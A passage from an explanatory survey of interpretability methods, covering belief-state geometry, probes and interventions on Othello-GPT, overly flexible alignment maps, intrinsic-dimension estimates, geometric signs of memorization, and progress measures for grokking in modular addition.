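Even with these controls, finding the fractal in Mess3 does not show that the network represents anything beyond the next-token probabilities. The probability that the next token is A is $0.11375 + 0.65875\,\eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is the probability of the first state, and the same formula relates the other two tokens to the other two states. The fractal is therefore also a rescaled plot of the next-token probabilities. Any network that predicts well must carry this information in its final layer, because it computes its predictions from that layer, but the information need not be in a form that a linear regression can read.

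A second process provides a better test because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and repeats this indefinitely. The best prediction is 50-50 for both the first bit and the second, but an ideal observer's belief state is different before the second, because it has already seen one of the bits that determine the third. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between belief states in the network's representation with the distances between the ideal ones, and found an $R^2$ of 0.95. When they used distances between next-token predictions instead, $R^2$ was only 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions that it did not need until later predictions.

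This result needed the activations of all the layers together, because no single layer represented the belief states well. The regression therefore has at least 256 inputs and at most 2,046 sequences of up to ten bits, so overfitting is a bigger concern than it was for Mess3. Shai and colleagues describe cross-validation and shuffling only for the Mess3 network.

The belief states might not have been linearly readable. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the task with the random bits perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly. They also cite a finding that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, represent the same geometry, so the geometry doesn't seem to be specific to transformers.

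The method is hard to extend to natural data. These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For a board game or a language, a belief state would have more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, so the network would have to compress it. The ideal belief states also quickly become impossible to compute for large processes. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the belief states to update its predictions.

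### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses a pond to illustrate the difference between containing information and using it. If somebody throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent or use the word. Similarly, a probe might recover a variable that a network does not use, so an intervention is needed to find out whether the network uses it.

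The best-known example involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. The legal moves therefore depend on the colors of the discs already on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves such as "A4", with no description of the rules or the board, and was trained to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. To rule out memorized sequences, they trained another network on games that used only three of the four possible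 opening moves. Its predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time, even though the test included games that began with the fourth.

They then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates, in per cent, across the eight layers.

| Probe | Random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9 | 20.4–23.1 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4–26.4 | 1.7–11.3 |

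Always guessing "empty" is right about half of the time. A probe on a network with random weights does much better, as expected, because the list of moves shows which tiles have discs on them. On that network, a probe with a hidden layer is barely more accurate than a linear probe, but on the trained network it classifies nearly every tile correctly, so its extra flexibility alone does not explain its success.

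To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it as follows:

1. They gave the network the first part of a game and picked one tile to change, for example from white to black.
2. Starting at a middle layer, they adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps, each of which made the probe more confident that the tile was black. If $x$ is the activation vector, $B'$ the altered board and $\mathcal{L}$ the probe's error, one step is
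$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$
where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.
3. They let the network compute the next layer and made the change again, because each layer also brings in information from earlier moves that still fits the original board.
4. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If there were $N$ legal moves, they took the top $N$ predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

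Over 1,000 cases, changing the activations reduced the network's average number of errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are a stricter test because the network can't have memorized what follows such a board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT, which predicts the moves of both players in turn, linearly represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate, while one for black, white or empty never got above 75.0%. Li and colleagues had used the black, white or empty labels, and concluded from their linear probe's failure that the representation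 was essentially nonlinear.

A linear probe fails on color because color depends on the product of two variables. Let $p = 1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is, and let $m = 1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. The disc is black exactly when $pm = 1$, which happens when $(p, m)$ is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. These are opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two corners. A layer that stores both $p$ and $m$ therefore contains the color, but a linear probe can't read it. This makes a linear probe's failure weak evidence that the network lacks a variable, unless the researcher has tried other ways to define the variable.

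(Nanda and colleagues report only 34–37% accuracy for a linear probe on random weights. This is far below Li and colleagues' figure, and even below what one gets by always guessing "empty", so the comparison within Li and colleagues' study is the safer one.)

The intervention is much simpler with the right variable. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the gradient method did. Removing a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that had just changed color, and subtracting it reduced the average less, from 1.69 to 0.49.

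### One procedure or many local rules

These experiments show that the board representation affects the predicted moves, but not how the network computes the board from the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves to play through the game and update the board after each move. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and games last up to 60 moves.

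Another interpretation is that the network computes the board from many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. In Othello, for example, a corner disc never changes color, so a rule can determine who owns a corner from a single move in the list. Other rules could be right most of the time but not always. Some researchers who have tried to reverse-engineer the network favor this interpretation, although they can't rule out that it also contains a single short procedure for computing the board.

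Several results fit the rival reading. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for the board succeeds even on a version of Othello-GPT with one layer, which can't play through the game move by move. Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the full network computes the board before the moves. For each position, they looked for the earliest layer from which the probe got all 64 tiles right, and the earliest from which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first, and this became more common toward the end.

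They suggest that late in the game the network can use something simpler than the whole board, because a larger share of the remaining empty tiles are legal moves. Yet changing the board representation still worked in late positions, averaging only 0.11 errors, so the network probably has more than one way to find legal moves. A successful intervention shows that a variable is one cause of the output, but there may be others.

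The altered boards that no legal game can reach test the step from the board to the predicted moves, which seems to work for any board. They don't settle whether the network uses local rules to get from the list of moves to the board. Leaving one opening out of the training data excludes memorized games but not local rules, because rules about small parts of the board would mostly still apply after an unfamiliar opening.

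Whether such rules count as target structure depends on which changes the user cares about. If they are right for every legal game, they are an unusual way to compute the same thing. If they are right only for the kinds of position common in random games, some of them are shortcuts, and unusual but legal games are the place to look for failures.

### When the map is too flexible

Othello-GPT's board variables lie along fixed directions, but variables in other networks may not. A nonlinear map from activations to variables could cover those cases, but interventions would not reliably catch its false results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a flexible enough map can make an intervention succeed on almost any network.

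They examine a method called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm and trains an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that rewrites an activation vector as two parts, $\phi(h) = (v, r)$. The part $v$ is supposed to hold the variable and $r$ everything else. The test uses two inputs. It takes $v_2$ from the second input, combines it with $r_1$ from the first, and converts the result back into activations:

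$$h' = \phi^{-1}(v_2, r_1).$$

The network then continues from $h'$. If it stores the variable in $v$, its output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap in the algorithm. The share of cases in which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy, then measure it on new pairs of inputs.

One of Sutter and colleagues' tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second person mentioned gives the object. Swapping in the value from a sentence where the first person gives should change the output to "Kristi".

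They tested this on Pythia language models with linear maps and with nonlinear maps of up to eight layers. The model with 410 million parameters begins to solve the task at about training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer map, alignment accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training and even before it began. The algorithm could also be aligned with the models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, and the alignment was better before training than after. If we accepted the test's results, we would have to conclude that random weights implement the algorithm.

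Another experiment used a small network that receives two pairs of vectors and decides whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, so a researcher might conclude that whether each pair is equal is easiest to find in the earlier layers. With a nonlinear map, the difference between layers disappeared. A nonlinear map also reached over 80% accuracy on a version of the network with random weights.

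Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It needs five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

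Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task fits the network perfectly under some alignment map. Roughly, this is because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can identify the input from them, run the algorithm itself, and put the variable's value in $v$. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can compute the algorithm's resulting answer and output activations that make the network give it.

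The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. It also assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover untrained networks. The experiments on untrained networks are separate evidence, and they are more worrying in practice because the maps found by ordinary training worked on new pairs of inputs.

Sutter and colleagues also trained the alignment map on one set of names and tested it on a different set, and the accuracy was low. This suggests that the earlier success came from the map learning what to do with particular names, much as a flexible probe memorizes the tags of particular words. A test set that shares its names with the training set can't reveal this, so the test examples should differ from the training examples in whatever the map could have memorized.

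Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions also restores much of the test's value. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own over the course of training. Still, the linear map sometimes did better than the model, so it may have learned some of the task too. The restriction also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. If a variable is present but lies along a curve, a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues think the trend in training makes the linear assumption more plausible here, but say they can't justify that intuition formally. They advise deciding case by case, and weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity when there is no reason to expect a linear one.

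Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network's representations would help in judging whether the trained network has learned the variable, since it measures how well the map can do without anything the network learned.

The Othello results are less exposed to this problem because the probes were trained only to read the board, not to change the network's moves. An alignment map, by contrast, is trained on the outputs it is supposed to explain. The Othello researchers did choose a few settings, such as the size of the change and which layers to alter, but these leave far less room for accidental success than an eight-layer alignment map does.

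## Geometric signs of memorization

Probes and alignment maps need a variable that the researcher can name. Without one, researchers can still measure the shape of a representation, which is the cloud of points formed by the activation vectors for all the inputs in a data set. A network that has learned a rule may arrange these points differently from one that has memorized its labels. But a difference in shape is harder to interpret than an accurate probe, because many things besides memorization can cause it.

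### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension, which Martini and colleagues used to check the pendulum network, is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. A common estimator uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ for each point, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors.

This ratio depends on the dimension because a ball's volume grows faster with its radius when there are more dimensions. Suppose that the cloud is locally flat, with $d$ dimensions and an even density. If the second-nearest neighbor is at distance $r_2$, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The inner ball of radius $r_2/m$ takes up a share $m^{-d}$ of the volume, so

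$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}.$$

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, describes this Pareto distribution as the basis of the two-nearest-neighbor estimator. Under it, the average of $\ln \mu$ is $1/d$, so for $N$ points

$$d \approx \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}.$$

If five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.7, the logarithms of the ratios add up to about 2.45, which gives $d \approx 5/2.45 \approx 2.0$. With ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.25 and 1.40, the sum is 0.84 and the estimate is about 5.9. Ratios close to 1 thus indicate a high dimension. Five points are far too few in practice, since the typical error is roughly $d/\sqrt{N}$ even when the assumptions hold.

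Noise about as large as the distance between neighbors can make the estimate too high, because it spreads the points in every direction and hides the flat surface they would otherwise lie on. Doimo's remedy is an estimator called Gride, which compares more distant neighbors, such as the second and the fourth. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that in high dimensions common estimators instead give values that are too low, and that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension.

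### Dimension across the layers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied the two-neighbor estimator to image-recognition networks in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019). The estimated intrinsic dimension rose over the early layers, fell over the later ones, and was always far below the number of units. Networks with a lower estimate in the last hidden layer were more accurate on test data. These results did not appear in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels, which are two of the null models needed to support such a claim.

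Memorization might keep the dimension high because a network has to keep two similar dogs apart if they have different random labels, while a network that recognizes dogs can discard most of the differences between them. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, list dimension estimates among the evidence that memorization of random labels happens in the later layers. But a low dimension, like compression, is not evidence that the network has avoided learning a shortcut.

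### What the estimates measure

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise over the early layers can't be a rise in dimension. Let $P(x,r)$ be the probability that a data point falls within distance $r$ of $x$. One standard definition of the dimension at $x$ is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln P(x,r)}{\ln r}.$$

On a flat surface, $P(x,r)$ is proportional to $r^2$ for small $r$, so the limit is 2. Suppose a layer $f$ stretches distances by at most some factor $L$, as matrix multiplication, $\max(0,z)$ and most other common components do. Every point within $r$ of $x$ then lands within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so the probability of landing that close to $f(x)$ is at least $P(x,r)$. The dimension at $f(x)$ is therefore at most $d(x)$.

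The true dimension of the representations can't rise from one layer to the next, but Schulte and Rügamer found that estimates of it rose in three language models. They also found rising estimates in an image network, even when they examined one class of images at a time.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 units wide. Neighboring points are separated almost entirely along the strip's length, so the estimated dimension is about 1. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, but it is defined in the limit as distances shrink to zero, while the estimator uses only the distances between actual points.

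Schulte and Rügamer reach a similar interpretation from their measurements. They use entropy, as Heap and colleagues did for tokens, but here it measures how evenly the principal components share the variance. In the example, it rises from almost 0 to 1 bit. In the language models, entropies of this kind rose and fell across the layers much as the dimension estimates did. Every layer had 4,096 units, so the number of units can't explain the pattern. Activations also grew larger from layer to layer, but uniform growth would leave every ratio $\mu$ unchanged, so size alone can't explain it either.

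They conclude that the estimated patterns are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension. That seems right, but the true dimension may not be what we want to know. They also prove that the true dimension is zero in every layer of a language model, because finite sequences of tokens produce only a countable set of points. It therefore can't distinguish a language model that memorizes from one that doesn't.

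The theorem concerns successive layers of one network, so it does not invalidate some of Ansuini and colleagues' comparisons. If networks with lower dimension estimates in the last hidden layer make fewer errors on new pictures, that correlation is useful whatever the estimate measures. One can also compare a network trained on true labels with one trained on random labels, provided that the architecture, the layer, the pictures and the number of points are the same. But a difference between their estimates need not mean that their true dimensions differ, because the networks may differ only in how they stretch the cloud of points.

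Anyone who makes such a comparison should also compute the entropy, which is simpler and may separate the networks just as well. This is unclear because Ansuini and colleagues reported that linear measures such as PCA did not show their pattern, while Schulte and Rügamer found that a measure based on the variance along linear directions does. The criticism applies less to the pendulum result, because the bias is small in low dimensions and the correct answer, two, was already known from physics.

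### What networks learn from random labels

A network trained on random labels still learns something general, which also complicates geometric comparisons with it. Maennel and colleagues show that its first layer learns the statistics of the inputs.

Their proof relies on symmetry. Suppose that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero and that the initial weights favor no direction. If we flip the sign of every input along one principal component of the data, the distribution of inputs stays the same. The random labels don't depend on the inputs, so the distribution of trained weights must stay the same under this flip too. Let $w_i$ and $w_j$ be a unit's weights along two different principal components. Flipping component $i$ gives

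$$\mathbb{E}[w_i w_j] = -\mathbb{E}[w_i w_j], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[w_i w_j] = 0.$$

The weights are therefore uncorrelated along the data's principal components, which means the weights and data share those components. Training can still change how large the weights are along each component.

Maennel and colleagues found the same alignment in small networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though real photographs aren't Gaussian. Throughout training, the first layer's weights stayed far closer to the principal components of small image patches than to a random set of directions. This happened with both true and random labels, probably because a patch a few pixels wide contains almost no information about the label. Alignment in the first layer is therefore a sign that the network was trained on natural images, but not that it has learned what distinguishes the classes.

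To test whether this learning is useful, Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then continued on 25,000 different pictures. In between, they rescaled the weights to their original size, because larger weights alone can change the speed of learning. In one setup, the earlier training helped the network learn the new pictures faster, whether their labels were true or random. In another, with a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, it slowed learning. They attribute the slowdown to the later layers, which had become specialized to the old labels and had more units stuck at zero. When the new pictures had true labels, the earlier training lowered final test accuracy in both setups.

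This fits a puzzling result from Graziani and colleagues, who could predict simple properties of pictures about as well from a network trained on random labels as from one trained on the correct labels. A network trained on random labels is a good null model for claims about the rule that connects pictures to labels, but a poor one for claims about the structure of the pictures themselves. Geometric signs of memorization are more likely to appear in such a network's later layers.

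### Spiky activations in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, which matters for privacy and copyright. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, derive a geometric sign of this from a small network that removes noise:

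$$h(x) = \max(0, W_1^\top x), \qquad f(x) = W_2\, h(x).$$

Each hidden unit responds to one column of $W_1$. Suppose that there are at least as many hidden units as training pictures, and that the pictures point in sufficiently different directions. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that training then has a solution (strictly, a local minimum of the loss) in which each picture $x_i$ takes up a column of its own:

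$$W_1 = W_2 = (r_1 x_1,\; r_2 x_2,\; \dots,\; r_n x_n,\; 0,\; \dots,\; 0),$$

where the $r_i$ are scaling factors. A training picture then activates one unit strongly and the others hardly at all. If instead there are many pictures of each kind and far fewer units than pictures, there is a solution whose columns contain the principal components of each kind. A picture then activates several units to a moderate degree. They found both arrangements in small networks trained on photographs of faces, the first with 5 photographs and the second with 10,000.

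They measure spikiness by the standard deviation of the activations in a middle layer. For eight units whose activations average 1, the standard deviation is about 2.6 if one is 8 and the rest are 0, but only 0.5 if four are 0.5 and four are 1.5. The table shows how well this measure separated memorized from new pictures in three full-sized models. AUROC is the probability that a memorized picture scores higher than a new one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns give the percentage of memorized pictures detected when 1% of new ones are wrongly flagged.

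| Model and training data | AUROC | Detected | Detected by an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, LAION | 0.987 | 96.1 | 91.5 |
| Diffusion transformer, ImageNet | 0.995 | 91.2 | 52.8 |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 98.4 | 1.3 |

Neither the spikiness measure nor the earlier method in the table needs the text prompt used to generate a picture. Another method, which does use the prompt, performed equally well on Stable Diffusion, at 0.986 and 96.1%.

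These are strong results, but the test sets contained equal numbers of memorized and new pictures. If only one picture in 1,000 were memorized, only about 9% of the pictures flagged by a detector with the Stable Diffusion figures would be memorized. The standard deviation also doubles if every activation doubles, so it measures the size of the activations as well as their spikiness. And the pictures that a model memorizes may be unusual to begin with, for example because they are simpler. Running the same pictures through a model that had never trained on them would help to separate the effect of memorization from the effect of the pictures themselves.

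Zhang, Li and colleagues added the average activations for a style or concept to the middle layer of Stable Diffusion. As they increased the amount, new pictures changed gradually, while memorized ones barely changed until the amount passed a threshold, then changed abruptly. This supports the interpretation that a stored picture depends on a few very active units.

### Loops among mislabeled pictures

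Other researchers look for loops in the cloud of points with persistent homology. This method connects all points within a threshold distance of each other, then raises the threshold. Loops appear as points connect, and they disappear once triangles of connected points fill them in. The persistence of a loop is the difference between the thresholds at which it appears and disappears. For four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, a loop appears at a threshold of 1 and fills in at $\sqrt{2}$, when the diagonals connect, so its persistence is about 0.41.

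Doubling the length of the square's sides would double the persistence without changing the shape. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026) therefore also divides the total persistence of loops by that of separate clusters, which grows in proportion to size. The researchers trained an image network on CIFAR-10 after selecting 25% or 50% of the labels for random replacement. They then compared 300 correctly labeled and 300 mislabeled training pictures within the same network, with eight training runs for each noise level.

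After 10 passes through the data, there was no detectable difference. After 50, mislabeled pictures had 29% more total loop persistence at the lower noise level and 37% more at the higher one. With size removed, the differences were 23% and 28%. Mislabeled pictures scored higher in all eight runs on each of these comparisons.

It is less clear that this is a sign of memorization. After 50 passes, the network gave only 7–11% of the mislabeled pictures their wrong label and still gave 71–79% their original one. The wrong labels had changed the representation, but the network had not yet learned most of them. The method could be useful as an early warning, or conflicting labels could disturb the representation whether or not the network memorizes them.

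Simpler statistics, the averages and covariances within each class, may also account for the difference. Sun and colleagues compared each group with artificial points drawn from Gaussian distributions that matched these statistics. The amount by which the real points' persistence exceeded that of the artificial points did not differ detectably between correctly labeled and mislabeled pictures. The two groups also differed in their mix of classes. The average length of the activation vectors estimated the share of wrong labels in a data set better than loops did, with an average $R^2$ of 0.936 against 0.908 across five combinations of network and data. Loops are also harder to compute and explain, so this evidence gives little reason to prefer them for that purpose.

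### Familiarity and memory

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, measure how much a network would have to change to fit a batch of examples. They keep its weight matrix $W$ fixed and train a small correction to it, called a low-rank adapter:

$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad E = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, so the correction has few parameters. If the network has already absorbed the examples, the relative size $E$ should be small. To get a reference point, they fit another adapter to the same examples with shuffled labels and compute

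$$s = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{shuffled}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{shuffled}} \rVert + \lVert \Delta W_{\text{correct}} \rVert}.$$

The score is $s = 0.5$ if the correct labels are no easier to fit than shuffled ones, and $s = 0.75$ if they need a correction a third as large as the shuffled labels do.

This looks like a test for memorized examples. It ranked batches of training images above other batches with an AUROC of 0.94–0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57–0.84 on CIFAR-100. Using the network's loss on each batch worked better, with an AUROC of 0.97–1.00 across both datasets.

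To test what the adapter detects, Arazzi and Nocera then measured $E$ for training pictures of a class, new pictures of the same class, pictures of things the network had not learned, and pure noise. In three network designs, training pictures and new pictures of the same class were indistinguishable, while unfamiliar pictures needed larger corrections. They conclude that the measure reflects familiarity with a kind of content rather than memory of an example. This is hard to reconcile with the high AUROC on CIFAR-10, although that result used $s$ and the later test used $E$ alone, which may explain part of the difference.

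In trained networks, $E$ separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 0.83–0.99. In untrained ones the AUROC was 0.21–0.25, which is below the chance level of 0.5, although Arazzi and Nocera describe it as a collapse to chance. Values this low mean that the order was usually reversed, so the pictures or the architecture may produce a difference in $E$ without any training. That difference goes the other way, so it doesn't explain the result for trained networks, but 0.5 is still the wrong baseline.

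A low $E$ is therefore compatible with either a general rule or a shortcut. Arazzi and Nocera mainly use the method to look for backdoors, which are shortcuts that an attacker has planted in the training data.

### Rules and exceptions in one network

Even a reliable sign of memorization would not show that a network lacks the target structure. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that their small network can store some pictures and generalize from others at the same time. When the training data contain many copies of one picture, that picture can take up its own column, while other columns hold the principal components of the well-sampled kinds of picture. A spiky response to one picture is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the rest.

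Language models can use a general rule even on examples they have memorized. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. They replaced the answers to 5% of the sums with answers in which every digit was wrong. By the end of training, the network reproduced nearly all the training answers, both correct and wrong, and solved nearly all new sums correctly.

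They then applied the network's own output step to earlier layers, which avoided using a probe that could have learned the answers itself. For the sums with wrong answers, this readout at layer 2 gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized wrong one about 10% of the time. One layer later, it gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorized one about 100% of the time. The network was still working out the correct answer on sums where it had learned to give a wrong one.

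Memorization even depended on the general method the network used to answer new questions. Du and colleagues trained another network on questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", again with some wrong answers. To answer a new question, the network has to work out who the mentor is. Removing the information about the mentor from a middle layer substantially harmed recall of the memorized wrong answers too, even though recalling a stored answer shouldn't need that information. The removal harmed answers to new questions more.

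In the addition network, memorization showed up as small exceptions in units that otherwise kept their old patterns. The network had memorized 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Memorization reduced one important unit's activation on this sum from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its responses to other sums largely the same. Restoring the earlier activations sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers without harming performance on new sums. A detector that looks for spikes would probably miss these exceptions, which are quite unlike a unit devoted to a single picture.

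Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, explain mathematically how a network can memorize and generalize at the same time. In their model, most labels follow a linear rule, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ are random "facts". They measure error on the facts separately from error on new inputs labeled by the rule.

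One learner they study compares each input with the training inputs and predicts from a weighted sum of the similarities. If $\rho$ is the inner product of two inputs, scaled so that an input has $\rho \approx 1$ with itself, a simple choice of similarity is

$$K(\rho) = a\rho + b\rho^2.$$

With 10,000 input dimensions, two unrelated inputs typically have $\rho$ of about $\pm 0.01$, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001. The term $b\rho^2$ therefore lets the learner correct its answer on one training input while barely changing its answers on the others. The $a\rho$ terms add up to a linear function of the input, which can match the rule. The relative sizes of $a$ and $b$ determine how the learner divides its capacity between the rule and the facts.

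Farné and colleagues compared a linear learner, which has $b = 0$, with two nonlinear ones, when 10% of the labels were facts and there were about 2.2 examples per input dimension. With a squared-error loss and the best penalty on large weights, all three got 20.84% of new inputs wrong, close to the 20.08% of an ideal learner that knew how the data were generated. But no penalty let the linear learner both recall the facts and apply the rule with reasonably low error, while one of the nonlinear learners could recall the facts almost perfectly and still apply the rule well. Since all three had the same best accuracy on new data, finding out which could store the facts requires testing them on the facts themselves.

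## Tracking representations during training

Training programs usually save copies of a network's parameters, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Researchers can run a check on every checkpoint and plot the results over time. Shai and colleagues did this and found that the fractal of belief states emerged gradually as their transformer's predictions improved. The layer, inputs and procedure have to stay the same across checkpoints, or the curve may reflect changes in the measurement rather than in the network.

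Occasionally, a curve shows that a structure formed before the ability it is supposed to explain. But nearly everything about a network changes during training. If test accuracy and the size of the activations both rise steadily, they will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. A monitor therefore also needs a null model, such as a second training run in which the network never learns the structure.

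### Modular addition

A progress measure is a quantity computed during training that tracks how a particular learned mechanism forms. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) derives two of them for small transformers that learn modular addition. Each transformer receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 60 and 70, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17.

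Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, and used weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

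Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network computes its answers. It treats each number as an angle, so that addition becomes rotation around a circle, and numbers that pass 112 wrap around automatically. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The steps are:

1. The embeddings turn $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and do the same for $b$.
2. The middle of the network combines them into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. It does this with the standard rules for the cosine and sine of a sum, such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, where $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$.
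3. The output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$. This equals 1, its maximum, when $c$ is the correct answer.
4. The network adds up these values over several frequencies and favors the candidate with the highest total.

The network in the main experiment used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The table shows this for 60 + 70, with equal weight on each frequency for simplicity.

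| Frequency | Candidate 17 (correct) | Candidate 9 | Candidate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates the three candidates (the exact value for 9 is 0.998), but the total clearly favors 17.

Interventions confirmed that the network relies on these frequencies. Removing any one of them from the outputs raised the loss considerably. Keeping only these frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

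### Restricted and excluded loss

The progress measures apply the same interventions to earlier checkpoints. The network's output scores for all pairs can be written as

$$z = z_0 + z_{\text{key}} + z_{\text{rest}},$$

where $z_0$ is constant, $z_{\text{key}}$ contains the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ contains everything else. The restricted loss is the loss of a network that outputs only $z_0 + z_{\text{key}}$. It falls when the addition algorithm starts to work on its own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the network outputs only $z_0 + z_{\text{rest}}$. A network that has memorized its answers has no reason to store them at five particular frequencies, so removing those should hardly affect it. A network that relies on the algorithm should start to fail on its own training data.

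Nanda and colleagues used the two measures to divide the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The training and test losses barely changed for 8,000 epochs, but the excluded loss shows that the network was gradually replacing memorized answers with computed ones during that time. It still did badly on new pairs because the memorized part interfered with the output. Test accuracy rose only after weight decay removed that part during cleanup.

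In a control run without weight decay, the network memorized its training pairs but never generalized, and its excluded loss did not rise. This is good evidence that excluded loss tracks the algorithm and doesn't simply increase with the length of training.

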